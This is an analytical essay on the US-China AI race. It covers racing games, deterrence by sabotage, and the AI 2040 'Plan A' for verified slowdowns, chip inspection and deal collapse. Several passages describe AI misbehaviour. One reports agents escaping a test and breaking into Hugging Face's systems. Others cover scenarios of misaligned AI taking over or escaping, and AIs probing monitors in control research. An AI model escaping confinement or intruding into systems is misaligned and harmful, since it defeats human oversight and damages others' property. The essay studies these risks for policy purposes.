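Knowledge of the teams' capabilities is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will take risks to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 30% at full enmity and 60% at half. Halving the enmity between two countries would therefore raise safety as much as doubling the lead.

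The pattern has exceptions. At low enmity and with µ = 1, two teams are safer when each knows both teams' capabilities (a 42% risk) than when each knows only its own (56%). Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. But the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, than when they know more.

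This complicates the case for governments inspecting each other's AI projects, since inspectors would reveal how close the race is. But the model doesn't let teams make agreements, as countries can, and countries need some knowledge of each other to trust an agreement.

### A two-country game

A smaller game, with invented figures, shows when two countries would stick to a slowdown. Each values its own victory at 1, the rival's at 0.3 and a catastrophe at 0. If both slow down or both race, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. A winner that went slowly fails to control its AI 10% of the time, and failure means catastrophe for both countries. The table shows a country's expected value when a winner that raced fails 30% or 40% of the time.

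| This country | Its rival | Racing winner fails 30% | Racing winner fails 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slows | Slows | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Races | Slows | 0.657 | 0.567 |
| Slows | Races | 0.279 | 0.252 |
| Races | Races | 0.455 | 0.390 |

If both countries slow down, each one's expected payoff is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.585. A country that races against a slow rival at a 40% failure rate gets 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 from its own victories and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 from its rival's, for a total of 0.567. This is less than it would get by slowing down, so mutual restraint is stable as long as each country can verify that the other is slowing down.

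At a failure rate of 30%, racing is the better choice for each country whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 0.455, although each would get 0.585 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a worse result for both. The better choice switches from racing to slowing down at a failure rate of 38%.

Above a 38% failure rate, the game is what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to slow down if the other does but race if the other races. At 40%, slowing gains only 0.018 if the rival also slows and loses 0.138 if the rival races, so a country should slow down only if it is at least 88% sure that its rival will too. At 50%, it needs to be only 48% sure. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and slowing alone 0, so each side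 needs to be only 11% sure. The example shows that a trust dilemma is possible, but it may greatly understate how much confidence each country would need.

The switching point also depends on how bad it would be to lose. If a country values its rival's victory at r, where 0 is as bad as a catastrophe, it switches from racing to slowing down when the failure rate reaches 0.5 − 0.4r. A government that considers a Chinese victory as bad as a catastrophe (r = 0) will race until the failure rate reaches 50%, while one that finds it fairly tolerable (r = 0.7) will stop racing at 22%. Aschenbrenner's warnings about permanent dictatorship are therefore an argument for accepting more risk of losing control.

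Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a similar rule. Two countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

where A and B are the values of finishing first and second, x is the chance that a cautious country beats a racing one, and c is the danger that racing creates for both. If c is larger, mutual caution is stable. They conclude that countries will keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the danger and have some way to coordinate.

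*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a more optimistic calculation. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement not to build superintelligence becomes stable at a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. These thresholds are so low partly because a pause in that game carries no risk, since nobody builds superintelligence, whereas in the worked game both countries still build it, but more carefully.

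The value assigned to catastrophe matters a great deal in the worked game too. Lowering it from 0 to −1, which makes catastrophe as bad as winning is good, reduces the risk from racing at which restraint becomes stable from 38% to 24%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes 15% as a reasonable estimate of that risk, based on surveys of AI researchers. At 15%, restraint would become stable only if catastrophe were nearly five times as bad as winning is good.

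The claim that a race is inevitable therefore depends on these numbers. Two people can both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the winner of a race would fail 5% of the time and the other thinks 50%. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no measured failure rate to check either estimate against.

### What the game leaves out

The two countries in the game agree on the failure rate, but real governments may not. If one puts it at 30% and the other at 50%, the first will race. The second then does better by racing too (0.325 against 0.225), even though it was willing to slow down. Persuading the more confident government that the failure rate is higher would help both countries, which gives a government reason to show its rival evidence of misalignment.

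The countries also move only once, whereas in reality they can watch each other and respond over months or years. In a repeated version of the game, Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation can survive even a prisoner's dilemma if ordinary AI is beneficial enough when both countries are careful and if the decisive breakthrough is unlikely to come soon. As the breakthrough gets closer, the countries gain less from being patient. If AI may surpass human researchers in 2027, as Kokotajlo's group expects, this way of sustaining cooperation could quickly stop working.

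The game leaves out competition between companies within each country. It also leaves out elections, although a president facing a vote in November may care more about winning it than about the next decade. A slow winner's failure rate is fixed at 10%, so a longer slowdown is no safer in the game than a short one. The game ends with the first superintelligence, but Roussel and colleagues point out that the loser might later build its own, which could be misaligned even if the winner's was not.

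The game also leaves out theft, sabotage and war. Adding them could make racing less attractive, since a country that races alone might provoke an attack, but it could also make slowing down less safe if the rival uses the time to steal models.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how rivals might restrain each other by threatening sabotage. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seems about to gain a decisive advantage, another can sabotage its project, most simply by hacking it. Each country expects this, so neither tries to gain such an advantage. The paper says this situation may soon exist even if no one plans it, and denies advocating attacks.

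In the two-country game, the threat of sabotage works by making a country that races alone less likely to win. If sabotage cuts that country's chance of winning from 90% to 70%, restraint is stable when a racing winner would fail more than 28% of the time, down from 38%. Sabotage therefore doesn't have to work every time to deter a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising but raise several objections. Sabotage would probably slow AI down without stopping it for good, and it could escalate into a military conflict. If AI projects became very hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which would be far more dangerous. This last objection conflicts with Aschenbrenner's demand that American companies lock down their models. Better security would protect the American lead from spies, but it would also remove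 the mildest way for China to respond to that lead.

Timing may be an even harder problem. A country can see a missile launch, but an intelligence explosion may look from outside like a data centre running as usual. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know much less, so it could easily act too late or attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence also leaves both sides able to retaliate after an attack, whereas a country that misses its chance to sabotage a superintelligence may not get another.

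Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend preparing for a rival's advances instead of trying to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI systems more resilient and develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. If this made a rival's victory worth 0.5 instead of 0.3, the switch in the worked game would fall from 38% to 30%. Good defences would protect a country that lost and also make it easier to slow down. They would do much less against a misaligned superintelligence, which could come from either side.

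### How long a leader can pause

A country can slow down alone only until its rival catches up. If it is L months ahead and continues at a fraction v of its rival's speed, its lead lasts L ÷ (1 − v) months. With a six-month lead, it could stop completely for six months or work at half speed for a year, and either would use up the whole lead.

Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would easily allow the six-month delay he had in mind. But 2026 estimates put the American lead over China at well under a year, and the leading American companies are closer to each other than to China. A six-month pause would use up most or all of such a lead. His argument for using a lead to work on safety is sound, but it mostly supports slowing down for a few months at a well-chosen moment.

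Choosing when to pause is difficult. A pause is probably most useful during an intelligence explosion, when researchers can study the dangerous system directly and use AI to help. But that is also when a lead is most valuable. In *AI 2027*, algorithms are improving at 50 times their normal speed by September 2027, so a two-month lead equals 100 months of ordinary progress on algorithms. A government that had raced for years to get that lead would find it very hard to give up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would even want to, since it has shown little concern about alignment.

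The worked game also offers little support for pausing alone. When two countries are equal and one races, the other does better by slowing down only if a racing winner would fail more than 76% of the time.

A country that is already ahead has more freedom to pause. In one version of Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries race. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good, and losing is worth nothing. The leader then does better to pause even if its rival keeps racing, although this cuts its chance of winning to 62%. The rival still does better to race. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". Although the leader is acting sensibly, the more reckless country still has a 38% chance of building the first superintelligence.

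Leavy's objection that a slowdown is a gift to China is therefore reasonable against an American pause that China ignores, but much weaker against a slowdown that both countries join. The company leaders who spoke up in September wanted a coordinated slowdown. Katzke and Futerman suggest a way for one country to bring this about. It can promise to slow down on the condition that its rival does too, and it loses little if the rival refuses. If the two are in a trust dilemma and the promise is believable, the rival's best response is to slow down too.

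## Plans for a verified international slowdown

A country that offers to slow down if its rival does too needs a way to check that the rival has. *AI 2040: Plan A* is probably the most detailed attempt to work out how the United States and China could check on each other, and what they should do with the time they gained. Kokotajlo's group wrote it as a story partly to test the policy. They called this method "scenario scrutiny" in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

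### From the 2029 deal to superintelligence in 2040

In *AI 2040*, AI agents improve during 2027 and 2028, but people still have to manage them, and even coding is not fully automated. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 election. According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but in 2029 the American president proposes a deal to China.

The group also wrote short stories about the alternatives. Plan D is to let the companies race. Plan C uses up the American lead to allow a few months of extra caution, and Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI. In all three, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Plan S shuts down the development of new AI.

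Kokotajlo explained Plan A at length in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the plan, the two countries ban intelligence explosions, so AI keeps improving at roughly its historical pace. Companies publish their research as they do it, which lets others catch up and prevents a monopoly. If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the computers the other built under it.

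Development stops completely for about six months in 2029 while the governments set up monitoring. When it resumes, companies may train new models only in licensed data centres, whose activity logs anyone can read. Data centres that serve customers stay private, and companies don't publish the finished weights, because terrorists could then remove a model's safeguards. The United States and China set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together. Over a year or two, the other countries with large AI programmes or important chip industries join.

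In the mid-2030s, AI matches top human experts in nearly every profession, and the countries stop making it more capable. Without the deal, it would have reached that level in 2030. (Kokotajlo once placed this second pause in the late 2030s, but *Introducing Plan A* and *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a review on the forum LessWrong, both put it around the middle of the decade.)

The pause gives researchers time to solve alignment. At first they assume the AIs may be misaligned, so they rely on controlling them. AIs from several companies watch each other's work, and other AIs try to get past the monitors so that people can fix the weaknesses they find. Researchers then change the training and examine the results until they have AIs that are honest, though perhaps not in every situation. These AIs do most of the remaining research. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking at 100 times human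 speed, which would provide the equivalent of 100 billion years of human thinking every year.

In the scenario, alignment has become a science by 2038. In 2040 governments give aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people continue to run ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows. Alexander admits in *Introducing Plan A* that the restart is quick for the sake of the story. He thinks people should wait if the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure. The plan allows this because the pause can last until alignment is solved.

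### An economy that nearly doubles every year

*AI 2040* depicts some of the fastest economic growth in any forecast. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, American output grows by slightly more than 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, or about 60-fold over the seven years. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs.

AI can have this effect without getting smarter, because companies keep making more of it. An AI as good as a top expert can do that expert's job, and with robots it can also do physical work. The human workforce grows by a percent or two a year, but Kokotajlo thinks the number of AI workers could double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can produce chips and robots. The table shows how one doubling would change the combined workforce of humans and AIs.

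| AI workers per 100 people working | After one doubling | Growth of the combined workforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1% |
| 10 | 20 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 91% |

If output rises in proportion to the workforce, people notice little change at first. But once AI workers greatly outnumber people, the economy grows almost as fast as the AI workforce.

In the story, growth gets so fast that the countries limit it. They confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and let the production of chips and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. Companies must buy permits, which cost about $200,000 per robot in 2032, when the American limit is 80 million robots. Selling all those permits would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of roughly 350 million Americans. This is close to the $45,000 "citizen's dividend" that the review gives for that year. Alexander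 has the payments start in 2033 at $25,000 and reach $1.6 million by 2035.

The plan is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. The robot economy doubles in about a year in both *AI 2040* and *AI 2027*, but in *AI 2027* superintelligences run it. In *AI 2040*, there are a very large number of AIs no smarter than the best human experts, and people have about five years to learn how to align them before anything smarter appears. Kokotajlo thinks even if AI stopped improving today, its effects over the next 20 years would be as large as the internet's.

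The LessWrong reviewer expects growth of 30% to 60% a year instead. Slower growth wouldn't weaken the safety argument, and might give governments more time to adapt. But it would leave less money to pay people who lose their jobs, and without those payments the deal might not survive several elections.

### How each country could check the other

AI training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Only a few companies design them, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few factories can make them. Under Plan A, both governments send auditors to the factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. They trace older chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. These chips then go to sites that the other country can inspect.

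The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to verify what AI developers do: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, devices in the hardware, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Each can detect different kinds of cheating.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory audits and sales records | how many chips exist and who bought them | may miss chips already smuggled |
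| Visits to data centres | whether declared chips are really there | slow and expensive |
| Video inspections | the same, at lower cost | a country can stage or fake the video |
| Location checks on chips | roughly where a chip is | don't show what it is doing |
| Monitoring devices | what a declared data centre is computing | need development and protection from tampering |
| Whistleblowers | violations that staff know about | staff may be afraid to speak |

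IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a way to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without giving another device the chip's identity.

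Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and its records cover the work of only 80,000, the other 20,000 may be training a secret model. For data centres that serve customers, Kokotajlo proposes kits that would prevent large training runs without interrupting service. The kits might do this by limiting how fast the chips exchange data, because a large training run needs thousands of them to work together.

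*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if countries allowed access. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the simplest version, each country would send people to touch the other's chips and confirm that they were cold and switched off. This requires no new technology, but nobody could use the chips until better monitoring equipment was ready. He estimates that a crash programme to build it would take 6 to 18 months and cost less than $10 billion. After that, monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

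Limits on research are harder to verify, since a few people can develop an idea in conversation. Plan A addresses this mainly by making everything that happens in the training data centres public. Kokotajlo worries that if auditors came once a month, a company could do something dangerous between visits, or persuade a few officials that a dangerous project was harmless. If the logs are public, rival companies have the expertise and the motive to object. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough.

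Publication would end the United States' lead in algorithms, but not its lead in compute. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese spies already get most of the algorithms. If neither country would accept publication, each might instead send the other AI auditors on a sealed device. The auditors would examine everything, report only whether the other side had broken a rule, and then be destroyed with the device. Nobody has built such a system yet.

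### How much could a hidden project do?

Plan A assumes that China, and perhaps the United States, will cheat. The AI Futures Project worked through a case in which the Chinese government hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. The danger from hidden chips depends on how much AI research needs compute. One example is a country that could reach superintelligence in one year with all its chips, but hides 1.5% of them and uses only those.

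| How research speed depends on compute | Speed of the hidden project | Time to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion | 1.5% of full speed | 67 years |
| With the square root | 12% | 8 years |
| Not at all | 100% | 1 year |

The group's own calculation gives more than a decade. This is one reason Plan A aims for superintelligence around 2040 and not much later. As chips and algorithms improve, a smaller hidden site becomes enough.

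Kokotajlo argues that if 1.5% of the chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could presumably get there in a few months using all of theirs. Anyone who fears that a small secret laboratory could succeed quickly should fear the present race even more. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that Plan A would work if compute turned out to matter little.

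A hidden project could also copy the published research. Partly for this reason, the countries in *AI 2040* try to get most of their progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. A hidden project that stole their algorithms would still need a very large number of chips to match those runs.

The worst case would be a new kind of AI, perhaps a more brain-like one, that needs far less compute. A defender of the plan replies in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that such discoveries have been rare and Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them. But the plan has to last for a decade in which AI research has vastly more AI labour than before, so the past rate may not be a good guide.

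### If the deal collapses

Suppose the countries are a year away from superintelligence when they sign in 2029, and the deal fails in 2033. With four years' worth of new chips, they might then need only a month to reach it. Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, calls the extra chips "dry tinder". If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the deal could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

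Plan A proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. Each country's chips could require a regular code from the other country and stop working without it. The countries could also build their new data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Troops could then seize the data centres, or the operators could destroy the chips before troops reached them, without anyone firing missiles at American or Chinese territory. Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" and would use both methods in case one failed.

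Davidson doubts that a country would carry out the threat, because its rival would destroy its chips in return. Kokotajlo thinks the prospect of heavy losses is useful, since it stops governments from using the threat in every trade dispute. He concedes that other countries might let an American president restart the race if the president made a fairly convincing case that it was safe.

The problem would get worse over time. In 2030 a country would lose some new data centres, but by 2039, after output had grown 60-fold with AI doing most of the work, it would lose most of its economy. The threat would therefore be least believable near the end of the pause, when AI was most dangerous. The incentive to keep the deal would also be strongest then, but that wouldn't help much if one government wrongly believed it had solved alignment.

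The LessWrong reviewer thinks Davidson puts too much weight on speed. By 2033 researchers would know more about alignment, so a faster race then might still be safer than one in 2029. That would depend on how much they had learned, which nobody can estimate well in advance.

### Limiting compute, banning research or pacing American companies

Davidson would rather stop building new data centres and let algorithms improve. If that deal failed, countries would need time to build the chips before they could use them. A supporter of a similar idea, "Plan A*", estimates in comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement that the plan could often gain 15 to 30 years.

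Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because people can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a chip. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely than larger models to break existing alignment methods. Extra compute can also help with safety, because a country with plenty of chips could run AI that reasons in readable English even if it needed ten times as much compute as AI that reasons in neuralese.

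The group's role-playing games offer a little evidence about strict compute limits without open research. In roughly two games under such limits, the players made hardly any progress on alignment for several years, then a new government lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over.

Plan S goes further by having every major country ban research on new AIs, though companies may keep running existing ones and build data centres for them. The authors imagine this research becoming as taboo as human cloning, with progress at least ten times slower. Kokotajlo expects such a ban to collapse eventually, and until then a hidden project would face no competition from legal ones. He would consider switching to Plan S if he came to believe countries could keep a deal for decades. The LessWrong reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough and thinks enforcement would need intrusive surveillance, because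 the line between permitted and forbidden research would be unclear.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is closer to Plan S than to Plan A. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the compute used to train any model, track AI chips and check how people use them. People could keep using today's AI. The draft sets the training limits in FLOP. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would have ruled out GPT-4, because training it used twice that much.

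The agreement also restricts dangerous AI research, because more efficient algorithms would make a fixed limit on training runs less effective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run after four years could achieve what would have taken 81 times as much computation at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, slow the research, or do both.

Some commenters on Plan A want to stop researchers from publishing or sharing any discoveries, since open publication has driven much of AI's progress. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, both could use it secretly. Publishing the algorithm would make it available to everyone, so neither policy works well once superintelligence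 needs little compute.

The AI Futures Project has also considered slowing American companies first. Kokotajlo suggested requiring them to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and training. He thought they were using perhaps half for research, so this would cut their research compute by 60%. If the amount of labour stayed the same, algorithms would improve about 37% more slowly under the square-root formula Cotra used. Kokotajlo guessed that overall progress would slow by 25% to 50%.

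Such a rule would be fairly easy to enforce and could start without China. Kokotajlo thinks it would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy many American ideas, and he now wishes *AI 2040* had started with American regulation. A government that has already restrained its own companies can make a more believable offer. But the rule wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion that needed only 20% of a company's compute, and a company could still increase its total compute each year.

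### Political will and concentrated power

*AI 2040* gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. He worries most about regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake, especially in the first few years.

China might agree to a slowdown because it is behind and would prefer a tie to losing, or refuse because its leaders expect to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is somewhat less likely to want a deal, since it is ahead, but he expects governments to change their minds quickly in a crisis. In several of the group's roughly 100 games, the two countries agreed to shut down their data centres after an AI escaped, though usually too late.

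A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the American government would take over the AI companies, as it arguably could under the Defense Production Act. The reader doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Nationalisation seems a plausible outcome in an election about AI. It wouldn't rule out a deal, since a nationalised industry could still admit inspectors and publish its research, but it would remove the competing American companies that Plan A relies on to check each other's work.

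Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies and argues with the others about what it sees in their logs, so Kokotajlo rejects the common criticism that the plan creates a global regulator. He thinks slower progress and open research would make it much harder for a president or chief executive to gain an overwhelming lead or train AIs with secret loyalties. But in one game that began with a version of Plan A, the American president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping, even though the AIs were aligned.

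Critics also fear that the plan would lead to surveillance of ordinary computer users. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan mainly covers specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000. Phones and laptops don't contain these chips, and hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute. This argument is convincing for the 2020s, but it will become less so if algorithms improve enough for ordinary hardware to train dangerous AI.

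Alexander tells people who worry about losing AI's benefits that the plan still delivers most of them, such as a cure for cancer by 2035. That depends on reaching expert-level AI and deploying it widely, which Plan S and the MIRI draft would prevent. The benefits won't reassure anyone who thinks expert-level AI is itself too dangerous, because they are a temptation to build it.

### Diplomacy and legislation in late 2026

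The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI but are far from a deal like this. Before the May 2026 summit ended, the American trade representative said chip controls were not a major topic, according to Fudan University. In September the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

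The incident channel may be the most useful of these steps. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders don't yet take loss of control very seriously, but might after more incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The two governments could use the channel to share evidence of such incidents, but it doesn't let either verify what the other is doing.

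Chip policy could help or hinder verification. Fudan University reports that in May 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced versions of a Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to include a way to verify their location. The bills were meant to stop smuggling, but location verification could later support a treaty. Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made a deal less likely so far, because smuggling may leave even the Chinese government unable to say where all its chips are. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

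Since November 19, 2026, the United States has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule could make a deal more attractive to China by showing that it can't easily catch up. But it would make verification harder if Chinese companies turned to smuggling instead, because inspectors can find a large overseas data centre much more easily than smuggled chips.

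Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill, which has not become law, resembles an American version of Plan S without China. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is much closer to the first principle of Plan A.

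The deal in *AI 2040* may come too late. It begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo's group forecast in November that AI would probably surpass human researchers during 2027. If the two governments started a crash programme in January 2027, Kokotajlo's estimate implies that the monitoring equipment would be ready between July 2027 and July 2028. Until then, they could verify a complete halt only by switching off the chips and sending people to check.
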